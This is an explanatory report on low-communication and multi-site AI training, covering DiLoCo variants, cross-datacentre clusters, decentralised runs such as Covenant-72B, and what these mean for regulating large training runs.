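Together, long intervals and compression bring the traffic down a long way. The average for each copy, in each direction, is roughly:

traffic = model size ÷ (H × step time × compression)

The table assumes steps of 10 seconds and the 1.34 TB of a model with 671 billion parameters.

| Method | Average traffic in bytes | In bits |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange at every step | 134 GB/s | 1,070 Gbit/s |
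| H = 100 | 1.34 GB/s | 10.7 Gbit/s |
| H = 100, 4 bits per parameter | 335 MB/s | 2.7 Gbit/s |
| H = 100, 150-fold compression | 9 MB/s | 71 Mbit/s |
| H = 500, 150-fold compression | 1.8 MB/s | 14 Mbit/s |

With H = 100 and 150-fold compression, the traffic falls by a factor of 15,000, and a good home connection could carry it. An all-reduce would nearly double the figures, as it does for ordinary gradients.

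These are averages, and a link must also handle the peaks. Each compressed exchange is about 9 GB, which takes 12 minutes at 100 Mbit/s. If training paused for the exchange after every 100 steps (about 17 minutes of work), the copies would be idle about 40% of the time. If training continued but needed the whole result within five steps, the link would have to run at 1.4 Gbit/s. Sending the model in fragments spreads the load, so the link can stay close to the 71 Mbit/s average.

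Latency hardly matters any more, because a delay of a tenth of a second is negligible next to an exchange that takes minutes. Rahman's simulations show no significant effect from latency.

No published experiment combines a model of this size with 150-fold compression and long intervals. Calculations show that the network could carry the traffic, but the model's quality has to be extrapolated from much smaller models.

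### Decoupled DiLoCo

In the versions described so far, every copy has to reach the exchange before any can use the result, so one slow or broken site holds up all the others. Failures are constant at large scale, because if each chip fails once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million chips has a failure about every 26 seconds.

Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, published in April 2026, lets the copies run at their own pace. A central program, the syncer, runs on ordinary processors and holds the shared parameters. The model is split into 24 fragments, and at each step the syncer collects one of them from the copies, applies the outer optimiser and sends the result back. The copies keep training during each exchange, which can take up to two steps.

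The syncer can proceed as soon as one copy has reported, but if there is time to spare, it waits briefly so that more can join. In a test with two generations of chips running at different speeds, removing this wait cut the average score on image tasks from 37.0 to 25.7. With the wait, the model did about as well as one whose copies all waited for each other, and no chips sat idle. The syncer also gives more weight to copies that have processed more text since the last exchange.

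The Decoupled DiLoCo team tested the design by simulating failures during real training. They measured goodput, the share of the cluster's time spent on useful training steps. With 1.2 million simulated chips, eight copies achieved 88%, compared with 58% for data parallelism using software that carries on with fewer chips after a failure. Google's announcement of the method (Douillard 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo*) reports 88% against 27%, but the 27% is for data parallelism without that software.

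In most tests, models trained this way did about as well as models trained with data parallelism. At 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, they scored about the same on text and slightly lower on images. A model with 2 billion parameters did slightly worse after 26 billion tokens of training and slightly better after 1.3 trillion.

The team also trained a real model with 12 billion parameters, with eight copies in four regions of the United States connected by links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Training was about as fast as with all the copies in one data centre, while data parallelism over the same distances was 10 to 20 times slower or worse. The team calls that comparison "somewhat contrived", because anyone planning to use data parallelism between regions would have reserved more bandwidth.

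These methods can also use chips that are free for a few hours. In one experiment, a run with four copies of the model grew to 16 whenever extra chips were available, which was for half of its computation. It finished in 62% of the normal time with no clear loss of quality. Data parallelism took 80%, because it has to pause while the added chips download the model.

### An objection about later training

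Most of this evidence concerns pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems. Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, found that a DiLoCo model can fail at this second stage. They pretrained a model with 550 million parameters using eight copies and H = 100, then gave it the same later training as a conventional model. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, the conventional model scored 33% and the DiLoCo model scored 25%, no better than guessing. Using data parallelism for the later stages did not help, so the damage came from pretraining. Acker and colleagues suspect that the copies' internal representations drift apart and no longer fit together after averaging.

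The Decoupled DiLoCo team ran a similar comparison on models with 5 billion parameters and found no such collapse. The DiLoCo model scored lower on one knowledge test (18.6 against 21.4), higher on mathematics (35.4 against 23.8), and about the same on coding and multilingual questions. The team thinks the earlier DiLoCo model did badly afterwards because it was already worse at the end of pretraining.

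The size of the early gap supports this. Acker and colleagues report that their DiLoCo model's loss was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the conventional model's. Charles and colleagues measured a gap of only 0.045 at the same model size and number of copies. The two used different data and intervals, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but such a large difference suggests poorly chosen settings. DiLoCo seems to be easy to get wrong at small scale, and matching the loss in pretraining is probably a precondition for everything that comes after.

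### What stays costly

DiLoCo replaces only the exchange of gradients between copies of the model. The chips running each copy still exchange data at every layer, which requires fast links. Each copy therefore has to fit in the memory of one pod, or of several well-connected pods.

At 16 bytes per parameter, a model with 671 billion parameters needs 10.7 TB of memory, or 38 of NVIDIA's Rubin chips, so it fits in one 72-chip rack. DiLoCo needs more memory because each copy of the model must also store the last shared parameters and the outer momentum. Douillard and colleagues put the extra at 66%, but most of it can stay in the server's ordinary memory until it is needed for a fragment. This reduces the extra memory needed on the chips to about 2% for a model with 100 billion parameters.

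Older and smaller groups of chips limit model size much more. In Rahman's simulations, a group of 16 H100s with 1,280 GB of memory trains a model with 91 billion parameters, and 16 of NVIDIA's GH200s, which have more memory, train one with 160 billion. If a developer adds more such groups but can't enlarge the model, the extra computation goes into training a small model on more text. With 34 groups of GH200s, the model is trained on seven times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends. Rahman estimates that this wastes over a third of the computation that remains after the other losses, but notes that the estimate overstates the waste in moderate cases, since developers often choose small models to save money on inference.

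A developer can also use pipeline parallelism to split one copy of the model across several sites, which send each other compressed intermediate results. This allows a larger model, but the sites must again communicate constantly, and the compression errors add up from stage to stage. Under Rahman's conservative assumptions, only 56% of the computation would be effective with eight stages.

The larger loss of quality usually comes from averaging many copies of the model. The Decoupled DiLoCo team found that the copies' changes are almost at right angles to each other and have little direction in common. Averaging M such changes of equal length gives a result shorter by a factor of √M, so with 16 copies the shared model moves only a quarter as far as each copy did. To correct this, the team averages the directions and lengths separately, then restores the full length. This helped considerably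 with 16 copies, but it doesn't bring the copies' directions closer together, and the model still did slightly worse than with eight or fewer.

Rahman combines the losses into a single estimate:

effective share of computation = interval factor × compression factor × averaging factor

The interval factor is 1 − α × log₁₀(H), where H is the interval in steps and α is about 0.05 for a model with 250 billion parameters. An interval of 50 steps therefore reduces effective computation by about 9%. Compression reduces it by 1%. The averaging factor ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15 and is the largest source of loss in most cases. The simulated runs keep 80% of their computation with two copies, 60% with seven and 37% with 34.

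The figure for two copies looks pessimistic, because Charles and colleagues measured no loss with two copies of a 10-billion-parameter model. The figures for dozens of copies are much less certain and could be too high or too low, because they rest on experiments with at most 16 copies and 16 billion parameters. The waste is small for a handful of large sites, but a developer using dozens of small ones should expect to lose more than half.

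### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning avoids many of these costs. Developers use it after pretraining to improve a model's reasoning, coding and other skills. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The work divides naturally into two parts:

- Generators hold a copy of the current model, write attempts and have them scored. This is inference.
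- A trainer collects the attempts and scores, computes the gradient, updates the parameters and sends the new version to the generators.

The generators don't need to communicate with each other, and they send the trainer little more than text. If each token takes 4 bytes to identify it and 4 for the probability the model gave it, an attempt of 10,000 tokens takes about 80 kB, and a million attempts take 80 GB. Sending a 671-billion-parameter model to a generator takes 1.34 TB, so nearly all the traffic flows from the trainer to the generators.

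The bandwidth required depends on how often the generators need a new version of the model. One update per hour takes 3 Gbit/s for each site, and one every ten minutes takes 18 Gbit/s. A smaller model with 32 billion parameters is 64 GB and would take about an hour and a half to send over a 100 Mbit/s connection. The generators can keep working with the old version while the new one arrives. The trainer uses the recorded probabilities to correct for the difference between versions, although the correction gets worse as that difference grows.

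Memory is also less of an obstacle, because a generator stores no gradients or optimiser data. At 1 byte per parameter, the 671-billion-parameter model fits on three Rubin chips, with some space left for the text in progress. Training it takes 38 chips.

The share of the work that can move to distant sites depends on how much of it is generation. Generation usually takes up most of the chips' time, even though it would be a quarter of the arithmetic if the trainer used every attempt once, since writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6. The model writes one token after another, which leaves the chips waiting for data from memory, and many attempts never reach the trainer. If all attempts at a problem succeed or all fail, for instance, there may be nothing to learn from comparing them.

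Rahman therefore treats pretraining as the hardest phase to distribute, and Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, consider later training particularly well suited to slow links. An early example is INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model that the startup Prime Intellect trained with reinforcement learning on scattered computers. The project showed that such training is possible, but whether it improved the model is in doubt. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though they add that the problem may lie in reinforcement learning methods generally, regardless of the network.

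The trainer is still an ordinary training job. It needs 16 bytes of memory per parameter, fast links between its chips, and a pretrained model to start from.

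## Training one model across several data centres

In multi-site training, one organisation trains a single model across several data centres that it owns or rents, usually because it cannot get enough electricity in one place. Researchers developed DiLoCo for slow links, but the companies with the largest training runs can afford fast ones. The best training method depends on how far apart the sites are and how much fibre the company can put between them.

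| Distance | One-way delay in the fibre | Suitable methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km, between buildings on a campus | 5 microseconds | Data parallelism, with an exchange at every step |
| 80 km, between neighbouring sites | 0.4 milliseconds | Data parallelism or pipeline parallelism |
| 1,000 km, between regions | 5 milliseconds | Data parallelism over very fast links, otherwise low-communication training |
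| 10,000 km, between continents | 49 milliseconds | Low-communication training, or reinforcement learning with distant generators |

### Why companies outgrow one site

A rack of AI servers draws 80 to 150 kilowatts, according to the network equipment maker Cisco, and the most advanced training runs need around 100 megawatts or more at a single site. Google expects to spend over $200 billion on capital projects this year. Even so, 张 reports in *谷歌AI基建主管谈* that the company's head of AI infrastructure, Amin Vahdat, regards power as the most basic bottleneck, ahead of chips and manufacturing capacity.

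Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* explains why it is hard to get large amounts of power in one place. In the United States, a request to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid takes over 55 months to process. Utilities hesitate to build power lines for one large customer, because demand for AI could fall or the customer could go bankrupt. The country's highest-capacity lines carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. But the grid has plenty of spare power spread across many places. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues that new data centres could use 76 gigawatts of existing capacity if they cut their consumption for 22 hours a year.

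Cooling and space can run short too. Converge Digest reports that, to find enough power and cooling for a cluster of 129,000 H100s, Meta emptied five neighbouring data centres, dug new fibre trenches and designed robots to move the racks. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, says clusters outgrow a single data centre at about 100,000 chips.

### Buildings on one campus

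Data parallelism works between neighbouring buildings much as it does within one. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this. On Meta's network, latency between chips in different buildings is 30 times as high as within a rack. Meta therefore keeps each copy of the model, which occupies thousands of chips, inside one building. It sends only gradients between buildings, and does so at every step.

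With 100,000 chips, failures are a bigger problem than distance. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes. If the whole cluster has to restart each time, it loses 10 of those minutes and spends only 44% of its time on useful work. They instead restart only the copy of the model that failed, while the others keep training. When that copy returns, it contributes a gradient of zero for one step while it loads the current parameters, then applies the same update as the other copies. In a test on 98,000 chips, this method cut the lost time to 3 minutes per failure and raised the share of time spent on useful work to 80%. In a smaller experiment with 256 chips, they found no significant effect on the model's quality.

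Meta's Prometheus cluster in New Albany, Ohio, is a campus of this kind. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has hundreds of thousands of chips in many linked buildings, and that Meta plans to expand it to about a million chips. Two years ago the site was a conventional data centre that ran web traffic. Meta has since added purpose-built halls and quickly built structures that Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics* describes as tents. SemiAnalysis' *Meta Superintelligence* reported in 2025 that Meta was also leasing sites from other companies and generating some of the power from natural gas on site.

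Meta trained Muse Wonder, one of its newest models, on the first phase of Prometheus. Goodput was over 85% in pretraining and over 90% in reinforcement learning. Interruptions came once per 47,000 chip-hours, or every 28 minutes for a job on 100,000 chips. Meta has since reduced the rate to one per 54,000 chip-hours, but at that rate a job on a million chips would still be interrupted about every three minutes.

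Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes the layer of switches that joins the buildings and connects them to other regions. Between two regions, it can carry 16 to 48 petabits per second (Pbit/s), where one petabit is a thousand terabits. At 16 Pbit/s, DeepSeek-V3's gradient would take 0.7 milliseconds to transmit. A building's chips can still send about 4.5 times as much data as its links to this layer can carry, which is tolerable if the heaviest traffic stays inside the buildings.

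### Sites tens or hundreds of kilometres apart

The industry calls networks that join separate data centres "scale-across", alongside "scale-up" for links within a pod and "scale-out" for links between pods. NVIDIA used the term in August 2025 to launch a version of its Ethernet equipment for such networks, as insideHPC's *The AI Superfactory* (2025) reported. Google's Virgo network joins 134,000 of the company's training chips at up to 47 Pbit/s and can extend over several data centres, according to Google Cloud. Sunkad and Baldonado (2026), of Meta, describe regional networks for longer distances in *OCP Summit 2026*, and Fierce Network reports that Meta plans to join regions hundreds of kilometres apart.

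Smaller companies are doing the same. WhiteFiber, a cloud company, combined two data centres 83 km apart into one cluster, according to *Scale-across AI*, a case study by its network supplier, DriveNets. Light covers that distance through optical fibre in 0.4 milliseconds, which hardly matters when gradients are exchanged once every several seconds.

The harder problem is avoiding data loss in transit. Inside a data centre, a switch running out of memory signals the sender to pause. Over 83 km, that signal takes 0.4 milliseconds to arrive, and the data already in the fibre takes another 0.4 milliseconds to drain. A link running at 800 Gbit/s delivers about 81 MB in that time, and the switch needs room for all of it. Meta therefore uses switches with large memories for its long links. *ScaleAcross* (2026) notes that RoCEv2, a protocol that chips use to access each other's memory over Ethernet,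 does not naturally extend to long distances. NVIDIA's equipment adjusts its congestion control to the length of the link, and the company says this nearly doubles the speed of exchanges between chips.

If a site is too small to hold a whole copy of the model, the developer can use pipeline parallelism, which puts different layers at different sites. This works best over dedicated fibre, because on a shared link one delayed message can hold up every later stage. *GeoPipe* (2025) combines dedicated optical links with a new pipeline schedule. In tests on models with 13 and 72 billion parameters, it cut the share of time chips sat idle by 79% compared with a standard schedule.

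### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design

Data parallelism also works over much longer distances if a company buys enough fibre. Epoch AI reports that NVIDIA tested it in 2025 on a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. In the same article, Epoch AI calculates what a far larger run would need.

The design is for a cluster that draws 10 gigawatts, the size that Epoch AI projects for the end of the decade. The cluster consists of 23 sites next to gas power plants in the eastern United States, each with between 300 and 800 megawatts to spare. Some of these plants run only when demand peaks. The largest, in Maryland, produces just 2% of what it could in a year. A ring of fibre 4,800 km long connects the sites, and each site trains its own copy of the model. The time for one exchange follows from four steps:

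- Ten gigawatts can power about 51,000 racks of 72 NVIDIA chips each. At 30% of their rated speed, they perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days.
- That is enough to train a model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them in use for each token, on 2,000 trillion tokens.
- Epoch AI extrapolates the results of Bergsma and colleagues to a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens. The run then takes 1.8 million steps of 4.8 seconds each.
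- At 2 bytes per parameter, the gradient is 1.15 petabits. The sites send pieces of it around the ring in both directions, so each link carries about one gradient's worth of data each way. At 6 Pbit/s this takes 190 milliseconds, and the trip around the ring adds 24.

The whole exchange takes about 220 milliseconds, less than 5% of a step. Even if every chip sat idle during each exchange, the run would take less than five extra days. In practice the delay would be shorter, because part of the exchange can overlap with computation.

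A link of 6 Pbit/s has 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but on land it is cheap compared with the data centres it connects. It needs about 120 pairs of fibres, and most of the expense is digging the trench, which costs about $53,000 per km. Epoch AI estimates a total of $410 million, with $290 million for the fibre and $120 million for the switches. The data centres would cost about $90 billion to build and the racks another $150 billion, so the network adds less than 0.2% to the total.

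At that price, low-communication training would waste more money than it saved. Exchanging 4-bit numbers every 100 steps would cut the required bandwidth 400-fold, to 15 Tbit/s, which a single pair of fibres can carry. But by Rahman's estimates, a run with this many copies would make effective use of only 37% to 60% of its computation. The company would waste around half of a $240 billion cluster to save at most $410 million.

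The result is sensitive to the batch size. For 2,000 trillion tokens, Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a critical batch size of about 360 million tokens, a third of Epoch AI's figure. Steps would then last 1.5 seconds, and the exchange would lengthen each one by up to 14%. To keep the increase below 5%, the company would need links of about 22 Pbit/s. Two of those would use all 44 Pbit/s of Ethernet capacity that Epoch AI calculates for the smallest site, leaving none for traffic between the site's own buildings. It would be easier to overlap the exchange with computation.

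Epoch AI also assumes that training works well within each site. The run is larger than 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the point at which utilisation starts to fall in Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model, although a batch of a billion tokens would raise that limit considerably.

Training across distant sites also has practical drawbacks, since every long link can fail and the builder needs permits in many states. A company with one large campus can also adopt any future training method, including those that need more communication. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to build the largest single sites they can and to spread out only when they must. It expects them to spread out above 10 gigawatts, with sites of a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts each. Prometheus fits this expectation so far, since Meta is filling one area with buildings before it connects distant regions.

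The run would be about 100 times as large as the one for xAI's Grok 4, which was the largest training run when the design appeared in 2025. Epoch AI chose pretraining as a worst case. It thinks a real 10-gigawatt cluster would spend much of its time on reinforcement learning and generating training data, both of which are easier to spread across data centres.

### Sites on different continents

Laying a private cable across an ocean is far harder than burying one beside a motorway, so sites on different continents usually have to share existing capacity. If two sites had all 200 Tbit/s of the MAREA cable to themselves, they could exchange DeepSeek-V3's gradient in about 54 milliseconds plus the travel time, which is short compared with a 20-second training step. But a company that leases only a small part of a cable needs a training method that sends less data.

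Suppose a developer trains a model with 32 billion parameters at two sites 14,500 km apart, connected by a 25 Gbit/s link. Light takes at least 71 milliseconds to travel that far through fibre, but bandwidth is the tighter limit because the 64 GB gradient takes 20 seconds to send. Exchanging it at every step would leave the chips idle most of the time unless the steps were very long. If the sites exchanged the same amount of data only once every 100 steps, and each step took 10 seconds, the transfers would add only 2% to the training time, even if the chips stopped for them.

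Using only two sites also protects the model's quality, because averaging two copies does little or no harm.

Groups with less money use similar methods to pool whatever computers they can get. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes a small model trained with DiLoCo on three different supercomputers. Communicating every 1,000 steps added only 6% to the training time. In one run, the software handled four site dropouts without losing or repeating any training data. But the model's perplexity was 34.7, worse than the 28.2 of a model trained at a single site, and this gap is much larger than in the best DiLoCo experiments. The paper describes the benefit as "operational rather than competitive", since the method combines scattered allotments of computer time into one training run.

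Reinforcement learning is easier to split across data centres, because the generators only need to receive new versions of the model. *TensorHub* (2026) reports a test with the trainer in one data centre and the generators in another. When every generator fetched the new version over the link between the data centres, each chip waited 7.8 seconds. TensorHub's software sends the new version across once and lets the other generators copy it locally. With this method, two chips waited 2.5 seconds and the rest waited 0.45 seconds.

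### Why limits on single sites fail

Spreading a training run over a few large sites does little to hide it. The smallest site in Epoch AI's design draws about 300 megawatts, as much as 240,000 American homes, and holds about 110,000 chips. Each site needs its own power supply, and the network needs permits for thousands of kilometres of trenches. Splitting the run into a thousand or more tiny sites could conceal it better, but Epoch AI sees almost no other reason to split a run this way.

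Training across several sites, however, defeats any limit that applies to each site separately. Suppose a government wanted to prevent 10-gigawatt training runs and allowed no site to draw more than 1 gigawatt. All 23 sites in the design would comply. The developer would lose at most five days and spend an extra $410 million, a small sum for a company that can afford the chips. To prevent such a run, the limit would have to apply to the total power drawn by all the sites used for it.

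Regulators would then need a way to tell which sites belong together. Several petabits per second of private fibre between two data centres is strong evidence that they form one cluster, because few other uses need that much. A 25 Gbit/s link, which has a sixteenth of the bandwidth that a single chip had in DeepSeek's cluster, is not evidence of this, because a large data centre needs more than that to serve its ordinary customers. A rule that grouped sites by the capacity of their links would therefore identify sites that use data parallelism but miss those that use low-communication training and most of those that use reinforcement learning.

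Grouping sites by owner would catch those cases but miss leased data centres, unless the rule counted chips by who uses them. Runs that cross borders are harder still to oversee, because neither government can inspect the whole cluster. Companies can have legitimate reasons to train across borders. *ScaleAcross* mentions rules that require data to stay in its country of origin. A developer can comply with these by training on the data locally and sending only gradients abroad.

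A limit on the total computation in a training run would apply wherever the chips were. To enforce it, inspectors would have to know what each site was working on and add up the computation that all the sites did for the same run.

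## Training over the public internet

In decentralised training, many independent participants train one model over the public internet, using chips they own or rent. The methods are largely the same as in multi-site training, but control over the run differs. A company that trains across its own sites can stop the run with a single decision, and a government knows whom to order to do so. Nobody would be able to stop a fully decentralised run that way. Kryś and colleagues ask policymakers to distinguish decentralised from multi-site training because the two raise different problems, though they noted in 2025 that no project was fully decentralised yet. The large runs of 2026 still depended on the organisations that started them.

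### What makes it harder

Home connections are far too slow to exchange a large model's gradients at every training step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts typical upload speeds at about 60 Mbit/s. Connections also vary widely. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko et al., 2026) describes a run in which the startup Pluralis Research invited the public to help train a model. Pluralis turned away anyone with less than 200 Mbit/s, and download speeds among the rest still ranged from 213 Mbit/s to 7.7 Gbit/s.

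Participants also come and go. Ordinary training software fixes the list of machines at the start, and if one disappears during an exchange, the whole job aborts. The Pluralis run had about 60 outside machines at any time, and in 40 days it recorded 669 arrivals and 607 departures. Arrivals cause trouble too, because a new machine's copy of the parameters is out of date by the time it has downloaded. Pluralis therefore had new machines receive updates for 400 steps and do trial work for another 100 before their work counted.

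If a project pays for work, participants can profit by sending invented or copied gradients, and others may want to sabotage the model. Repeating a calculation isn't enough to catch them, because chips round numbers slightly differently and even honest results don't match exactly. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) suggests that participants pay a deposit. The project would recalculate a few contributions, allow for small differences, and destroy the deposit of anyone whose work was wrong. If cheating on a task saves $1 of computing and the project checks one task in 100, the deposit has to exceed $100 to make cheating unprofitable.

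Memory is the last obstacle, because few people own enough chips to hold a full copy of a large model. Pipeline parallelism removes the need for each participant to hold a full copy, but it works only if home connections can carry its constant traffic.

### The runs so far

In 2021, volunteers took 22 days to train a language model with tens of millions of parameters on consumer hardware. Long reports that a standard server with eight chips would have needed over three months. The table shows the main runs since then. The FLOP figures are based on 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, except for Pluralis-8B, where the developers measured the computation.

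| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Who supplied the chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | late 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved participants |
| Consilience (first run) | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone with eight B200s |
| Pluralis-8B | May–June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3.1 × 10²² | Pluralis and the public |
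| Orion-100B | mid-2026 | 100 billion | 0.001 trillion | 7 × 10²⁰ | One company, renting |

Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 using DiLoCo on up to 14 servers, each with eight H100s. Epoch AI estimates that the model is about as capable as a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with a similar amount of computation. Prime Intellect then turned to reinforcement learning with INTELLECT-2, but it trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a conventional cluster.

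### Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B appears to be the largest decentralised pretraining run completed so far. The company Covenant AI organised it through Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own digital currency (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). Each participant needed at least eight B200 chips, which together have roughly 1,500 GB of memory. The model takes up about 1,160 GB at 16 bytes per parameter.

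Training went in rounds:

- Each participant trained its own copy for 20 minutes, or 30 steps.
- It divided its changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and kept the 64 largest in each. A kept number takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block shrinks from 131,072 bits to 896. This is the 146-fold compression. Error feedback saved part of what was left out for later rounds.
- It uploaded the result to cloud storage. A program called the validator chose up to 20 contributions, and every participant downloaded them and applied the average.

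The exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the chips spent 94.5% of the time computing, compared with about 82% for INTELLECT-1.

The reported connection speeds don't fit this timing. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 110 Mbit/s for uploads and 500 Mbit/s for downloads. At those speeds, uploading a compressed contribution of about 2 GB would take 2.4 minutes and downloading 19 others would take 10 minutes, so the chips would compute only about 60% of the time. The speeds would roughly fit the timing if the limits were really in megabytes per second, or 0.9 Gbit/s up and 4 Gbit/s down. In that case, the participants had connections typical of data centres, and the run provides little evidence about training from home.

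To catch cheats, the validator measured how much a contribution improved the model on a small sample of text. It also compared the improvement on the text assigned to that participant with the improvement on other text. Someone who copied another participant's work would tend to do no better on their own assigned text than on other text, and received a negative score if they did worse. The software scaled contributions to a typical size so that no single one could dominate the average. On average, 24.4 participants submitted work in each round, and the validator used 16.9 of the contributions. At least 70 participants took part over the run.

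The results are close to those of two models trained on conventional clusters with somewhat more computation. All numbers except the FLOP counts are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | K2 (65 billion) | Llama 2 (70 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
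| ARC-Easy (easier school science) | 71.8 | 55.8 | 80.9 | 76.0 | 79.6 |
| PIQA (everyday physics) | 77.4 | 76.1 | 81.6 | 82.5 | 82.6 |
| OpenBookQA (basic science) | 43.8 | 35.2 | 44.0 | 48.0 | 49.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |
| Training computation (FLOP) | 6 × 10²² | 2.9 × 10²³ | 4.8 × 10²³ | 5.5 × 10²³ | 8.4 × 10²³ |

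After further training as a chatbot, Covenant-72B beat the chat versions of both models at following instructions and at competition mathematics. It did worse than K2 on school mathematics (63.9% against 79.0%) and worse than both on a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

The comparison doesn't measure how much the compression and averaging lowered the model's quality. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and developers have learned a lot since then about choosing training text. Covenant-72B also finished its pretraining on higher-quality data. A fair test would train the same model on the same text in one cluster, and nobody has published one at this size. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, writes that people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but that it looks a bit old-fashioned in 2026.

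### Splitting the model among participants

Two later projects tried to let people with a single chip take part. Pluralis-8B spread its model's layers over seven stages, with several machines at each. A batch of intermediate results passed between stages would normally be 671 Mbit, which takes over three seconds to send at 200 Mbit/s. Pluralis designed the layers so that participants had to send only about 1% of that, and the transfer usually took less time than the computation. Every 20 steps, machines at the same stage averaged 5% of their parameters with each other, using a different 5% each time.

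The run was joined by 330 outside machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards. Per unit of rated computing power, the network processed text 63% as fast as an H100 cluster. Pluralis also trained a reference model on reliable hardware, but only for the first 27,000 of the 60,000 steps, during which the reference had a slightly lower error. Both models used the same compression, so the gap reflects only the harm done by uneven and unreliable participants.

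Pluralis supplied much of the computing power itself. It ran the first and last stages alone, which accounted for 30% of the total, and kept four machines at each of the five stages in between. If those 20 machines were as fast as its others, Pluralis provided more than half of the computing power.

Cruz's *Orion-100B* reports that the company Macrocosmos split a 100-billion-parameter model over 48 separate A100 chips in five American data centres. Macrocosmos stopped the test after about two days to save money, when the model had seen 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of Covenant-72B's total. Cruz points out that a Covenant participant had to spend about $50 an hour on chips, while a single A100 costs $1.25 an hour. This makes joining much cheaper but not the training itself, because all 48 chips cost $60 an hour and, from the reported speeds, did only slightly more work than one Covenant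 participant.

BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes plans to train a model about 14 times the size of Covenant-72B, but there is no sign of a finished model.

### Epoch AI's forecast

In December 2025, Epoch AI calculated that the largest decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold per year, while the largest training runs overall grew about fivefold per year. The decentralised runs were still around 1,000 times smaller and would take about five and a half years to catch up if both trends continued.

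Epoch AI thinks bandwidth would not prevent this. It estimates that stronger compression would allow a model eight times as large as INTELLECT-1, which would take 64 times as much computation to train properly. Letting the chips keep computing while they exchange data would allow the model to double in size again, requiring another four times the computation. Together, these changes would allow a run of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is still well short of the largest runs, so the rest of Epoch AI's argument depends on combining methods that nobody has tested together at scale. Epoch AI also estimates that averaging 10,000 copies of the model would require six times as much computation for the same quality.

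Ege Erdil, whose work on data movement underlies much of the earlier analysis of single clusters, is more sceptical. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, he considers it almost impossible to train a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers, because the internet is too slow and unreliable. Covenant-72B is evidence against a strict version of this view, but its participants used data-centre chips. The best evidence that training on ordinary computers can work is Pluralis-8B, which used a fifteenth as much computation as Covenant-72B.

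The harder question is where the chips would come from. There were about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in the world when Epoch AI wrote, and the largest data centre had only about 300,000, so in theory the spare capacity is enormous. But the companies that own most of the chips have better uses for them. Epoch AI therefore looks at what earlier networks managed to gather:

- Folding@home, in which volunteers simulated proteins for medical research, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. A network that fast could complete a run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days.
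- Bitcoin, which pays its participants, uses equipment worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy a gigawatt-scale AI site that could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

From these examples, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, but that their training runs won't reach the frontier this decade.

Long (2024), in *Decentralized Training Looms*, draws a bolder conclusion from Bitcoin. Bitcoin's machines used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, some 70 times as much as the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024. Long expects a network with similar rewards to surpass any company and train the best models. But Bitcoin machines work independently and can't train AI. Their owners also receive a currency they can sell at once, whereas someone who helps train a model receives a share in something that may turn out to be worthless. AI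 companies have also grown since 2024, and Google's planned capital spending for this year is over six times the value of Bitcoin's equipment.

The runs of 2026 suggest slower growth than the forecast assumed. Covenant-72B used eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 did about 15 months earlier. That is about fivefold growth per year, no faster than at the frontier. At the forecast's rate of 20-fold per year, the increase would have been about 40-fold. Large runs are rare, so a single new one could change this estimate.

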